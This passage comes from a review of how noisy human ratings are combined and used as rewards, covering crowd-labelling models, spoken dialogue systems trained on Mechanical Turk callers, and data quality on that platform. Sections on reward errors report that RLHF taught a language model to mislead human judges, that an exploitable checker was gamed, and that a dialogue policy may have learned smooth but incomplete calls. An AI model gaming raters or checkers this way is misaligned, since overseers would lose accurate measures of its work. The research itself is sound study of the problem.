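The next round repeats both steps with probabilities in place of verdicts, so call 8 counts as 0.36 of a success and 0.64 of a failure. Its probability of success then falls to 0.25. The rounds continue until the numbers stop changing. Dawid and Skene call this procedure, known as the EM algorithm, "a slow but sure way" of finding the values that make the observed ratings most probable. It can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers often run it from several different first guesses.

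Because the matrix records a rater's answers separately for successful and failed calls, the model can use ratings from people whose overall accuracy looks too low to be useful. If someone labels every successful call a success, but also half of the failed ones, their "success" ratings are unreliable but their "failure" ratings are completely reliable. A worker who answers "success" for 90 percent of calls regardless of the outcome has the same two numbers in both columns, which cancel out, so their ratings don't affect the result.

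Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, tried the model on a hard task, choosing which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. They took 45 words with about 1,000 sentences each and collected up to 25 answers per sentence from 228 workers. Trained students had done the same task, and for 20 of the words their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was below 0.50. For 42 of the 45 words, the model used the crowd's answers to assign a sense with more than 99 percent probability to 80 percent of the sentences. Each label cost 33 cents, compared with 70 cents for the students' labels. The high probabilities partly reflect the model's assumption that the answers are independent, since 25 independent answers are enough to make almost any label nearly certain. Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge that the model should be less certain where workers tend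 to have trouble with the same sentences.

The manual of Stan, a current statistics package, still includes the Dawid and Skene model, and most later methods modify it.

### Hard items, further labels and spammers

One modification accounts for differences in item difficulty. In the original model, a rater who happens to get hard items looks less accurate than one who gets easy ones. *Whose Vote Should Count More* (Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, 2009), on labeling large collections of images, estimated each image's difficulty and each rater's ability. The benefit depends on the data. On the sentence pairs collected by Snow and colleagues, Bob Carpenter's model with item difficulty was right 93 percent of the time, and so was a simpler model without it.

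Difficulty also affects whether money is better spent on rating old items again or on rating new ones, since each rating costs the same. Sheng and colleagues simulated this choice by corrupting the labels in 12 standard data sets and training classifiers on the result. In one data set, the task was to sort mushrooms into two classes. When raters were right 60 percent of the time and 100 mushrooms were already labelled, adding labels to those helped more than labelling new ones. Labelling new mushrooms helped more when raters were right 80 percent of the time and 50 were already labelled.

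Sheng and colleagues found that buying further labels for the items with the most evenly split votes does worse in the long run than giving every item the same number of labels. This rule kept selecting the same few contested items, so items on which the first raters had agreed on a wrong answer never got more labels. If raters are right 60 percent of the time, an item with 600 votes for and 400 against is practically settled, while three unanimous votes still leave a 23 percent chance that all three are wrong, assuming both answers were equally likely to begin with. A better rule combined the probability that the majority was wrong with the classifier's own uncertainty about the item. With such raters, it produced an average accuracy of 79.5 percent, against 73.7 percent for spreading the labels evenly.

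Raykar, Yu and colleagues (2010), in *Learning From Crowds*, trained the classifier and estimated the raters' error rates together. They worked on medical scans, where only a biopsy can show whether a lesion is cancer, and most training labels are radiologists' opinions. In each round, the method estimates the true answers by combining the radiologists' labels with the classifier's predictions from each lesion's size, shape and other features, then retrains the classifier on the improved estimates. This is close to what a developer wants from ratings of conversations, because a reward model does the same job as the classifier. In principle the method can use items with a single rating, since it can compare that rating with the classifier's prediction.

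Raykar and colleagues ran a test on 2,115 lesions with biopsy results, using simulated ratings from two expert radiologists and three novices. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random cancer above a random harmless lesion. Training on the joint estimates gave 0.913, training on majority votes 0.882, and training on the biopsy results 0.915. The simulated radiologists behaved exactly as the model assumes, which real ones do not. With four real radiologists and 75 lesions, the joint method still produced a better classifier than majority voting (0.879 against 0.828), but its estimates of the true answers were barely better (0.944 against 0.937).

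MACE, a program for identifying workers who answer without looking, uses a simpler model. Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, assume that for each item a worker either gives the true answer or "spams", meaning that he or she picks an answer from some personal habit, such as always clicking the first option. The program estimates each worker's habit and probability of answering honestly, which is called the competence score. Hovy and colleagues accept that it is unrealistic to treat every honest answer as correct, but with fewer quantities to estimate, the program is less likely to be misled by coincidences.

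They tested MACE on three of the tasks from Snow and colleagues. MACE was right on 93 percent of the sentence pairs, compared with 90 percent for a majority vote. On the order of events, MACE scored 94 percent and the vote 93, and on the senses of "president" both scored 99. With ten mostly honest workers per item, a majority vote makes few errors to correct. MACE's competence scores were more useful. They had a correlation of at least 0.90 with workers' true accuracy on all three tasks, whereas the correlations for a worker's average kappa with the others were 0.70, 0.80 and 0.13. The 0.13 was for the "president" task, where nearly everyone was right and most answers were the same, which makes chance-corrected measures like kappa unreliable.

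### Correcting scores on a scale

Scores on a scale bring a further problem, because raters who agree about every call can still use different numbers. Suppose Dana scores three calls 3, 4 and 5, and Eli scores the same calls 1, 2 and 3. If Dana then gives a new call a 4 and Eli gives a different new call a 3, Dana's call gets the higher raw score, even though 4 is an ordinary score for Dana and 3 is the highest Eli gives.

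The usual remedy is to standardise each rater's scores, as PARADISE did with its measurements:

standardised score = (score − rater's average) ÷ rater's standard deviation

Subtracting each rater's average removes generosity or severity. Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, makes the scores of a rater who uses the whole scale comparable with those of one who stays near the middle. After both steps, Dana and Eli have identical scores on the first three calls.

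Standardising works only if each rater has seen a comparable mix of items. If Dana happened to get the best calls, standardising erases a real difference between those calls and the others. It also requires several scores from each rater to get a reliable average, and about half of the workers in the Cambridge crowd trial made fewer than three calls.

A model of rater severity treats the score as a sum:

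score = true quality + rater's offset + noise

The offset is positive for a generous rater and negative for a severe one, and some raters are noisier than others. Snow and colleagues fitted such a model to the headline scores, using expert scores to learn each worker's offset and noise. To combine several ratings of an item, we subtract each rater's offset and take an average, weighting each corrected rating by one divided by the variance of that rater's noise. If Dana is one point too generous with a noise variance of 0.25, and Eli is one point too severe with a variance of 1, their weights are 4 and 1. A 5 from Dana and a 2 from Eli become 4 and 3 after correction, and the estimate is (4 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5, or 3.8. On the headlines, this method improved the correlation consistently but only slightly, by an average of 0.6 percent.

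Raykar and colleagues estimated the noise without expert scores by alternating between estimates of the true values and of the raters' precision. Their version has no offsets to correct for raters who consistently score too high or too low. Offsets can be added, but without an outside standard they only show how generous raters are relative to one another, and they would not change if everyone scored one point too high.

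### One true answer and independent mistakes

Raykar and colleagues acknowledge in footnotes that their assumptions are not entirely true. Almost all radiologists recognise an advanced cancer, so their answers are correlated, and some radiologists are better at particular kinds of lesion. The assumptions fail in more damaging ways for subjective ratings.

Even when raters choose among dictionary senses, there is not always one correct answer. In Passonneau and Carpenter's study, the trained students often chose the sense of "meet" that means filling a want or need, where most crowd workers chose the one that means satisfying a condition. The next edition of the dictionary dropped the sense that the workers preferred. For those sentences, the model had been estimating which of two senses was correct when the distinction between them was doubtful.

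Satisfaction may have no single correct answer. An item with 600 votes for and 400 against is settled if the 400 are mistakes. But if 1,000 people listen to the same call and 400 dislike the system's manner, their disagreement is itself a result, and reducing it to "success" discards it. The crowd workers who read bus-line transcripts for Yang and colleagues agreed fairly well on what had happened in a call but poorly on whether the system was good. A model that assumes one true answer suits the question of what happened, but when applied to quality it will give a low competence score to anyone with unusual standards, because it cannot distinguish them from a careless rater.

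Independence matters even for factual questions. If five raters all overlook the same things, their vote is right no more often than one of them would be. The Dawid and Skene model can do even worse, because it estimates each rater's accuracy from how well the raters agree with one another. In the worked example, it favored Ann's ratings because Ben and Cal had made their mistakes on different calls. If both had rated all of calls 2 to 5 as successes, perhaps by overlooking the same missing address, the majority would have counted all eight calls as successes. Ann would then look like a rater who had missed five successes out of eight, even if she was the only one reading carefully. The Cambridge callers who marked failed calls as successes made this kind of shared error.

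Test items with known answers offer some protection against a bias that all raters share, because they let researchers compare raters with an outside standard instead of with each other. Snow and colleagues could have detected such a bias among their workers this way. Developers can write test items about whether the system gave a phone number, but not about whether a caller was satisfied.

### Filtering by agreement

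Many researchers use these models to decide whose ratings to delete. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers to judge from a tweet and its photograph how long the author would stay in the city. Five workers, all with approval rates above 95 percent, judged each tweet, and they had to spend at least five seconds on each task. For each batch, the researchers computed the workers' MACE scores, deleted every answer from the lowest-scoring worker and recomputed Krippendorff's alpha, repeating this until alpha reached 0.6. They report discarding about 30 percent of the answers for failing sanity checks or looking like random clicks. After all the filtering, each tweet had an average of 2.5 answers left, and alpha averaged 0.68.

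That alpha of 0.68 is poor evidence that the remaining answers are reliable. Hovy and colleagues had warned in 2013 that removing the workers who agree least always raises agreement, whatever the quality of their work, and that the process has no natural stopping point until only one worker is left. They designed MACE to give weak raters less weight without deleting anyone. Yu and colleagues also had language models judge the tweets, and the filtered human labels matched the models' labels on only 36 percent of them. On another 32 percent, the workers' label was a stay of under a day and the models' label was more than a month. The models may well have been wrong on many of these, but a gap this large leaves the reliability of the workers' labels in doubt.

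To test what such filtering removes, researchers need data in which the spammers are already known. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) considered 22 data sets and found only two that were available and had kept the spammers' answers. In one, 123 people rated 350 items for harmful language, and in the other, 207 Mechanical Turk workers answered 16 questions about their experience of the work. Separate quality checks had identified 15 and 19 percent of the participants as spammers. Fleisig and colleagues ranked everyone by MACE score, by average kappa and by CrowdTruth, an agreement-based measure that allows for ambiguous items. They then removed people from the bottom of each ranking.

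On the harmful-language data, MACE and kappa separated spammers from honest raters most accurately when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 percent. On the workers' survey, no method did better than removing nobody. As the researchers removed more people, the average rating drifted away from that of the honest participants, and the range of opinion usually narrowed, most of all with CrowdTruth. They recommend removing fewer than 5 percent. The exact figure is uncertain because it rests on only two data sets, and it applies to questions of opinion. Heavier filtering may do less harm on questions of fact, including ones nobody can check, such as how long someone stayed in a city.

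The methods failed partly because spammers did not behave as expected. Most gave answers that were statistically similar to everyone else's. The few who stood out kept giving the same answer, which made them less random than honest raters. If that answer is also the most common one, a spammer agrees with other people fairly often and can score higher than an honest rater who disagrees with the majority. On a telephone line where most calls succeed, a worker who answers "success" without listening will agree with nearly everyone, and a filter based on agreement is more likely to remove the person who noticed the failures.

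## Training telephone systems on Mechanical Turk ratings, 2011 to 2017

A telephone system that learns from its callers gets only one rating per call, so a model cannot compare several people's ratings of the same call to estimate how often each of them is wrong. Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues (2011) tried to train such a system in *On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*. The Cambridge laboratory's system gave information on about 400 restaurants, pubs and bars. It started with a policy that chose actions at random and learned from Mechanical Turk workers who called it and rated the calls.

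Until then, developers had mostly trained such policies on simulated callers, because the usual learning methods needed around 100,000 calls. But the Cambridge simulator had taken several person-years to develop, and a policy that works well with simulated callers may not work well with real ones.

### Learning from one key press

Each worker received a randomly generated task, such as finding a pub that allows children and has a television, and getting its address, phone number and postcode. At the end of the call, the worker pressed 1 to report success or 0 to report failure. Under the laboratory's usual formula, the system earned 20 points for a reported success and lost one point per turn. It updated its policy after every call. In 24 days, 252 workers made 2,960 rated calls.

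The learning method, GP-Sarsa, estimates how many points the rest of a call will bring if the system takes a given action in a given situation. It also estimates how uncertain that figure is. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes similar situations have similar values, so one call provides evidence about many situations the system has not yet met. To keep the problem small, the researchers summarised each situation in four features, such as the system's confidence in its best guess about what the caller wanted, and limited the system to eleven basic actions.

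A learning system has to try actions whose value is uncertain, but trying them blindly is unpleasant for callers. Gašić and colleagues had the system draw a random value for each action from that action's range of uncertainty and take the action with the highest draw. Suppose one action has an estimated value of 12 points with a standard deviation of 1, and another has 10 points with a standard deviation of 4. The second action will have the higher draw about three times in ten, so the system keeps testing it. An action with an estimated value of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 will almost never be chosen, because even its likely highest values are well below those of the other two.

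Early calls went badly. On 29 May a worker asked whether a pub allowed children, and the system replied with the pub's phone number. Later in the call it said the worker was looking for a French restaurant. By 4 June another worker could ask for a pub with a television that allowed children and get its address, phone number and postcode without difficulty. After 680 calls, callers reported a success rate statistically indistinguishable from that of a policy trained on the simulator, although speech recognition was slightly worse during the live training.

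The researchers also used simulated callers to compare two kinds of error. In one test, the system misunderstood callers at rates that varied between 0 and 50 percent. In another, it received the wrong reward 30 percent of the time. The wrong rewards did considerably more damage. The system was designed to handle misunderstandings by tracking several possible interpretations of what the caller wanted and asking again when needed. Its only protection against wrong rewards was a fixed allowance for noise.

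Wrong rewards also reduce the average difference in reward between successful and failed calls. If 30 percent of the rewards are wrong, then before the deduction for length a successful call receives 14 points on average and a failed call receives 6, so the difference falls from 20 points to 8.

### Ratings and completed tasks drift apart

The policy's success rate slowly rose and fell during training, with about 1,500 calls between peaks, although Gašić and colleagues had expected it to level off. The 2,960 calls covered fewer than two of these cycles, and performance had also fluctuated considerably in training on simulated callers, even without errors, so the cycle may not mean much.

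The researchers compared every call with its task sheet, checking whether the system had named a suitable venue and whether it had also supplied all the details on the sheet. Early in the trial, callers' ratings rose and fell with both measures, but after about 1,500 calls the ratings and the measures diverged.

Speech recognition had got worse by then, but that did not explain the divergence. At comparable rates of recognition error, callers reported more success in the second half of the trial than in the first. Gašić and colleagues therefore compared how callers had rated completed and incomplete tasks in the live training and in separate trials of the random policy and the policy trained on the simulator. The last row of the table is the rate for completed tasks minus the rate for incomplete ones.

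| | Random policy | Policy during learning | Policy trained on simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 114 | 2,960 | 466 |
| Tasks fully completed | 17.7% | 53.8% | 63.7% |
| Calls rated successful | 36.3% | 76.9% | 85.7% |
| Completed tasks rated successful | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Incomplete tasks rated successful | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Gap | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

Callers passed about a quarter of incomplete tasks with the random policy and about two thirds with the trained policy. The difference between the pass rates for completed and incomplete tasks measures how well ratings indicate whether a task was completed. It would be 1 if ratings always matched the task sheet and 0 if callers passed completed and incomplete tasks at the same rate. The difference is half as large for the trained policy as for the random one.

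Measuring only overall agreement would have revealed little of this. The figures in the table imply that ratings and task sheets agreed on about 75 percent of calls with the random policy, 70 percent during learning and 71 percent with the trained policy. Agreement stayed level because the trained policy failed less often, so callers had fewer failures to miss.

Gašić and colleagues suggest that callers easily recognise a failure when the system behaves irrationally, but find it harder when the system behaves sensibly, and then lean towards "success". Irrational behaviour also seems to have lowered the ratings of completed tasks. Under the random policy, callers rated a fifth of these tasks as failures, although that figure is based on only about 20 calls. Su, Gašić and Young add in *Reward Estimation for Dialogue Policy Optimisation* (2018) that paid callers worry that their answers will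 affect their payment, and that members of the public may not want to be impolite.

The share of incomplete tasks that the Cambridge callers caught fell from 74 to 32 percent. Similar declines occur elsewhere. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people's error rate in judging a language model's answers to questions rose from 42.9 to 58.5 percent after the model was trained on human feedback. Automatic checkers can have the same problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a checker that caught 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a strong one.

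### What the smaller gap costs

Completing a task raises the expected reward by 20 times the gap, which is 10.8 points with the random policy, 7.4 during learning and 5.2 with the trained policy. The figure for the learning period is close to the 8 points in the simulation with 30 percent wrong rewards.

The deduction for length stays the same when the gap shrinks. Suppose the system needs six extra turns to supply everything on the task sheet. With accurate ratings, it loses 6 points for those turns and gains 20. At the trained policy's rates, it gains only 5.2, so it would score higher by ending the call early.

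Asking more people would not necessarily help. If five independent raters each pass a failure 57 percent of the time, the probability that at least three of them pass it is:

0.060 + 0.227 + 0.342 = 0.63

Once the system is good, a majority vote is therefore wrong more often than a single rater. A single rater passes 68 percent of the trained policy's failures, and a majority would pass 81 percent. Voting does help while the system is bad, since it would reduce the share of the random policy's failures that pass from 26 percent to 11 percent.

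A stricter rule that required at least four of the five raters to report success could work better. Based on the rates during learning, about 97 percent of completed tasks and 29 percent of incomplete ones would pass. This estimate assumes that raters make mistakes independently, but people who overlook a missing postcode often do so for the same reason.

Callers may be less to blame than the table implies, since some tasks were incomplete only because the caller forgot to ask for something. Such calls seem to have made up about 16 percent of the total in the crowd trial by Jurčíček and colleagues.

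If callers forget requests equally often under every policy, calls with forgotten requests make up about a fifth of the random policy's incomplete tasks and nearly half of the trained policy's, because the trained policy makes fewer mistakes. If callers also rate all of these calls successful, and rate the system's own failures successful at the same rate under both policies, the share of incomplete tasks rated successful would rise from 26 percent under the random policy to about 49 percent under the trained one. This rough estimate suggests that forgotten requests explain a good part, but not all, of the actual rise to 68 percent.

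### Random errors and errors a system can exploit

In theory, a reinforcement learner can tolerate wrong rewards as long as the average reward for each action is right. Gašić and colleagues point out that this holds for an unlimited number of calls, but a system that has to learn quickly needs individual rewards to be close to the average. Recent experiments with language models show that the pattern of the errors can matter a lot.

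Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained models to write short Python programs, rewarding each program by the share of tests it passed. For each exercise the model wrote a group of programs, and training favoured the better ones. They deliberately reversed the test results for some groups. With 30 percent of groups reversed, an eight-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points lower than the 89 it reached with correct results, but with 40 percent reversed the loss was substantial.

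Reversing the results of a whole group inverts its ranking, so the correctly ranked groups outweigh the reversed ones as long as they are in the majority. Errors in individual programs did more harm. With 10 percent of the results wrong, the model's best score was 86.4 when the errors were in individual programs and 89.1 when they were in whole groups, though the first figure comes from only two training runs. A wrong key press on the telephone line resembles an error in an individual program because it affects only one call.

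All of these errors were random, so the model could not learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may ruin it. In one experiment they describe, a checker wrongly accepted answers to arithmetic problems if the answers contained the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent for a model trained with a correct checker.

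Callers probably made both kinds of mistake. Some were slips of attention, but others depended on the system's behaviour, since callers were more likely to pass an incomplete call if it went smoothly. A policy could therefore learn to produce smooth, incomplete calls. The divergence after call 1,500 is consistent with this, but Gašić and colleagues did not show that it happened.

### Keeping only ratings that match the task

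One remedy is to discard every call on which the caller's rating doesn't match the task sheet. Gašić and colleagues tested this on 1,952 recorded calls from the 2011 trial, of which 1,362 had a matching rating. They trained one policy on all of the calls and another on only the matching ones, then tested both on simulated callers. The second policy did clearly better, despite having 30 percent fewer calls to learn from.

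*On-line Policy Optimisation of Bayesian Spoken Dialogue Systems via Human Interaction* (Gašić, Breslin and colleagues, 2013) used the same filter during live training. The new system described each situation with 129 features instead of four, and some of its tasks were harder. A caller might have to ask for a second restaurant, or accept a Chinese one after hearing there was no suitable Vietnamese one. Ratings matched the task sheet on 1,081 of the 1,274 calls, and this time learning was smooth.

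The researchers then tested the policy on 410 further calls, and 96.8 percent succeeded, apparently by the callers' own ratings. The success rate was 93.5 percent for a policy trained on 10,000 simulated calls and 91.2 percent for one trained on 100,000. About 1,000 calls with people had produced a better policy than any amount of simulation the team had tried. It is unclear how much the filter contributed, because the researchers had also changed the system and how it explored new actions, and they did not train a version without the filter.

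A less obvious drawback of the filter is that it removes the failures callers did not notice. At the 2011 rates, it would reduce the share of incomplete tasks from 46 percent of calls during learning to 28 percent. The system no longer gets a reward for the unnoticed failures, which is an improvement, but it gets no penalty for them either, so it learns about failure only from cases obvious enough for callers to report.

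Filtering also wastes paid calls. In a later experiment, the laboratory needed about 850 calls to obtain 500 usable ones. Filtering requires a task sheet, so it cannot work with members of the public, but the laboratory kept using it for paid callers. Su, Gašić and colleagues (2016), in *Continuously Learning Neural Dialogue Management*, first trained a neural network to imitate an existing system and then trained it further on 200 filtered calls. Callers rated 98.2 percent of calls successful after the extra training and 94.5 percent without it, a difference within the margin of error for 110 test calls each.

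### A success predictor trained on simulated callers

To avoid needing a task sheet, Su and colleagues trained a neural network in 2015 to predict from the record of a call whether it had succeeded. After each turn, the network received what the caller had probably said, the system's estimate of what the caller wanted, what the system did next and how long the call had lasted. Its prediction at the end of the call set the reward. They did not use callers' ratings to train the policy.

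The network learned from simulated calls, for which the correct verdict was known. Simulated callers never forget to ask for anything, so in their calls the system completes the task exactly when it answers every request. A network trained on these calls should therefore learn to check whether the system answered what the caller asked, and should give the system credit even when a human caller forgets to ask for the address.

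After training on 18,000 calls, the network was right on more than 93 percent of new simulated calls, and it was still fairly accurate after training on only 1,000. Su and colleagues then used it to train policies on live calls from Mechanical Turk workers, and used the filter to train others for comparison. Each policy learned from 500 usable calls. In a final test with 300 calls for each method, callers reported success in 89.5 percent of calls with the network's policies and 84.9 percent with the filter's. They also rated call quality slightly higher with the network's policies, at 3.94 against 3.77 on a scale from 0 to 5. Either difference could be due to chance, but the network did at least comparably well without discarding any calls or using a task sheet.

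The network needed a simulator, but simulated callers fail differently from people. Su and colleagues compared the two in a 2018 article and found that successful calls looked similar, since both kinds were short and direct. Failed simulated calls mostly continued to the 30-turn limit, whereas people hung up at all stages, whenever they lost patience. A network trained on simulated calls can therefore learn that long calls are failures, which is little help in recognising a failed call when the caller gives up after three turns.

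### A reward model that asks only when unsure

In 2016, Su and colleagues returned to callers' ratings, but used them to train a reward model and used that model to train the policy. The model and the policy learned together from the same live calls. The researchers hoped the reward model would reduce the effect of careless ratings and let them avoid asking most callers for a rating.

To make calls of different lengths comparable, a neural network first compresses each one into a list of 64 numbers, from which a second network can approximately reconstruct the call. The researchers trained both networks on 8,565 earlier calls by Mechanical Turk workers. They did not need ratings for this, because the training compared each reconstruction with the original call.

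The reward model is another Gaussian process. It predicts the success of a new call from the ratings of similar ones, and it measures similarity with a formula called a kernel. For two calls with lists d and d′, the kernel is:

k(d, d′) = p² × exp(−‖d − d′‖² ÷ 2l²) + σₙ²

Here ‖d − d′‖ is the distance between the lists, l sets how quickly similarity fades with distance, and p sets how far the model's predictions can range. If p and l are both 1, the first part of the formula is 1 for identical calls, 0.61 for calls at a distance of 1 and 0.14 for calls at a distance of 2.

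The last term, σₙ², allows for noise. In the standard form of this model, it applies only when a call is compared with itself, and it represents the part of a rating that doesn't help predict the ratings of similar calls. It keeps the model from having to reproduce every rating exactly, so if nine similar calls are rated "success" and a tenth "failure", the model can treat the tenth as a mistake. The researchers' program found the values of p, l and σₙ that best fit the ratings so far.

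For each new call, the model computes an average score μ and a variance σ², which is large when it has seen few similar calls. It converts these into a probability of success:

probability of success = Φ(μ ÷ √(1 + σ²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The system asks the caller for a rating if the probability lies between 0.15 and 0.85. If μ is 1.5, for example, the probability is 0.93 when the variance is close to zero, so the system does not ask, but 0.77 when the variance is 3, so it does. At the start of training the system asks every caller, and the range narrows to its final limits over the first 50 calls.

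When the system asks the caller, the answer sets the reward and becomes a new example for the reward model. Otherwise the model's prediction sets the reward. Su and colleagues compared this arrangement with three others, training three policies for each. The table gives the percentage of calls that callers rated successful.

| Source of the reward | Calls 400 to 500 | Calls 500 to 850 |
|---|---|---|
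| Ratings that match the task sheet | 85.0 | not continued |
| Predictor trained on simulated callers | 89.0 | not continued |
| Every caller's rating | 90.7 | 87.1 |
| Reward model with noise term | 91.7 | 90.9 |

For the first 500 calls, using every rating as it came worked about as well as using the reward model. The reward model did better only later in training, by a statistically significant 3.8 percentage points, which Su and colleagues attribute to the noise term. Training with the reward model also required far fewer ratings, 454 in 2,550 calls, or 18 percent.

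The model was less accurate at predicting failures. Callers had rated 204 of the other 2,096 calls as failures, and the model identified only 52 percent of those. It classified 95 percent of the 2,096 calls correctly, but a program that always predicted "success" would have classified 90 percent correctly. Su and colleagues explain that successful calls dominated the training data as the policy improved, which biased the model towards predicting success.

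All of these results use callers' ratings as the standard, even though the method is meant to correct those ratings. If the model had detected a failure that the caller overlooked, the evaluation would have counted this as a mistake. The model predicted failure only when the caller had also reported one, so it never corrected a rating that was too generous. It differed from callers only by predicting success for calls that they had rated as failures.

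This is expected, because the noise term corrects for random error but not for bias that callers share. It can discount a rating that conflicts with the ratings of similar calls, but if most callers pass calls with a missing postcode, their ratings agree and the model learns to pass such calls too.

The size of the remaining problem is unknown, because Su and colleagues did not report how many tasks were complete. If their callers noticed failures as rarely as the callers who tested the trained policy in 2011, they would have reported 32 percent of incomplete tasks as failures. A model that recognises about half of those reports would catch roughly one incomplete task in six. Without a count of completed tasks, the rise from 87.1 to 90.9 percent could mean that the system failed less often or that callers noticed fewer of its failures.

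The filter's last place in the table is also hard to interpret. Su and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it discarded so many calls. But it was also the only method that took the task sheet into account, so a comparison based entirely on callers' ratings puts it at a disadvantage. The methods were designed for members of the public, but all of them were tested on paid callers because the laboratory had no service that would attract the public.

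### Feedback depends on what the learner did before

The noise term treats a rating as the true value plus an error of constant size. In MIT's earlier experiment with *Sophie's Kitchen*, players changed how they used rewards as the game went on, which gave reason to doubt that people's feedback is so stable. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on the learner's earlier behavior.

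The researchers asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided the green squares. After every step, the worker moved a slider between −50, for severe punishment, and 50, for generous praise. The researchers had programmed the dog's walks in advance, so it was not learning from the ratings. In the first two walks, some workers saw a bad dog that walked straight across the green squares, others a mediocre dog that took a detour around them, and others a good dog that took the best route. On the third walk, every dog took the detour.

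The table shows the workers' feedback on the first step of that third walk.

| Earlier behaviour | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Mediocre | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The dog took the same step in all three cases. Workers praised the step when the dog had been walking over the green squares and punished it in the other two cases. Their feedback depended on whether the dog was improving, so a learner that treated the feedback as a fixed score for the step would reach contradictory conclusions.

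MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than the learner's usual behaviour:

advantage = value of the action − value of the current policy

If crossing the green squares is worth 2 points, the detour 6 and the best route 10, then the advantage of the detour is 4 for the bad dog, 0 for the mediocre dog and −4 for the good dog. This explains why feedback changed from praise to punishment, but not why the mediocre dog got the harshest feedback. With an advantage of 0, it should have received neutral feedback. The difference between the mediocre and good dogs was not statistically significant, so workers may have punished any dog that failed to improve.

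The researchers based a learning algorithm called COACH on this idea. Positive feedback makes it take the recent action more often, and negative feedback makes it take the action less often. An older algorithm, TAMER, treats feedback as a measurement of how good the action is and learns to predict that feedback. The two behave differently when a trainer starts giving less praise. In one demonstration, the trainer gave a robot many quick rewards for standing still when it saw a ball, and later a single reward for the same behaviour. Under TAMER, the smaller reward lowered the estimated value of standing still, and the robot moved off. Under COACH, any reward strengthens the behaviour.

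With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned only the three simpler ones. This was more a demonstration than a test, because the only trainer was one of the researchers, who knew how both algorithms worked.

The dog trainers were harsher towards a dog that had done well before, while the Cambridge callers were more lenient towards a system that worked well. The trainers had watched the dog's earlier walks and could see every wrong step, whereas the callers were judging whether they had completed a task and could easily miss a detail that the system left out. In both cases the same behaviour could earn a different reward at a different stage of training, which an error term of constant size cannot represent. Gašić and colleagues had recognised this limitation in 2011, when they called for an estimate of noise that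 changes during training.

The finding has since influenced how researchers think about rewards in general. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends it to rewards that programs compute, arguing that any signal measured against the learner's current ability is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. But changes in the learner's ability do not explain all the variation in people's feedback. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), 50 people gave live feedback to programs playing three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek, and often gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play within the same game.

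## Careless and dishonest answers on Mechanical Turk, 2010 to 2022

The Cambridge callers and the dog trainers mostly seem to have tried to do what researchers asked. Requesters on Mechanical Turk could not always count on this. Psychologists studied the problem most thoroughly. They moved much of their research to the platform from about 2010, and their questions about opinions and personality, like ratings, have no correct answers to check against.

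### Why psychologists trusted the platform

When Michael Buhrmester and Samuel Gosling came across Mechanical Turk in 2009, they suspected it was too good to be true. *Amazon's Mechanical Turk: A New Source of Inexpensive, yet High-Quality, Data?* (Buhrmester, Kwang and Gosling, 2011) compared its workers with the people psychologists usually studied. The workers were much more diverse than American college students and slightly more diverse than other internet samples. Their answers were at least as reliable as data from traditional methods. Better pay and shorter tasks attracted people faster, but pay within a realistic range did not affect the quality of the answers.

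Other early studies checked whether familiar experiments worked on Mechanical Turk. *The micro-task market for lemons* (Ahler, Roush and Sood, 2021) reports that in these studies workers were about as attentive as people in a laboratory, showed the same cognitive biases, and responded to experiments about as strongly as other samples did.

Buhrmester, Talaifar and Gosling (2018), in *An Evaluation of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, its Rapid Rise, and Effective Use*, cite a count showing that the number of papers using Mechanical Turk data in the more influential social science journals rose from fewer than 50 in 2011 to more than 500 in 2015. They mention speed, low cost and ease of use as attractions, and some universities had no other pool of participants. The pool had roughly 7,000 active workers, fewer than its reputation suggested, and about half of them left and were replaced every seven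 months. Findings about the workers of 2010 were therefore weak evidence about those of 2018.

### The 2018 "bot scare"

In August 2018, Ryan reported in *Data contamination on MTurk* that, of 1,097 responses to a study of political advertising, fewer than expected contained usable scores on a test of automatic associations. Other researchers found similar problems in their own data. In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss recalls gibberish in the text boxes, random multiple-choice answers and groups of participants who all seemed to be in the same unlikely place, such as a lake in Kansas. In one study, participants expressed warmth towards Nazis and Ku Klux Klansmen.

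The Monkey Cage's *How the Venezuelan economic crisis is undermining social science research* (2018) reports that Sean Dennis, Brian Goodson and Chris Pearson found people abroad answering surveys meant for Americans. These people connected through virtual private servers, rented computers that made them appear to be in the United States. Some spoke little English, and they were more likely to answer at random. Many researchers instead blamed bad answers on bots, programs that fill in surveys automatically.

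*After the Bot Scare* (Moss and Litman, 2018) tested the two explanations. The study was done for CloudResearch, a company that sold tools for recruiting Mechanical Turk workers. It compared people connecting through about sixty suspicious locations with everyone else. Both groups passed the tests for bots, which included picture puzzles and hidden questions that only a program would answer. The people at suspicious locations did poorly on every measure of answer quality, and almost all of them failed questions about American culture. One of these questions asked for the name of a pictured eggplant, which is called "brinjal" in India.

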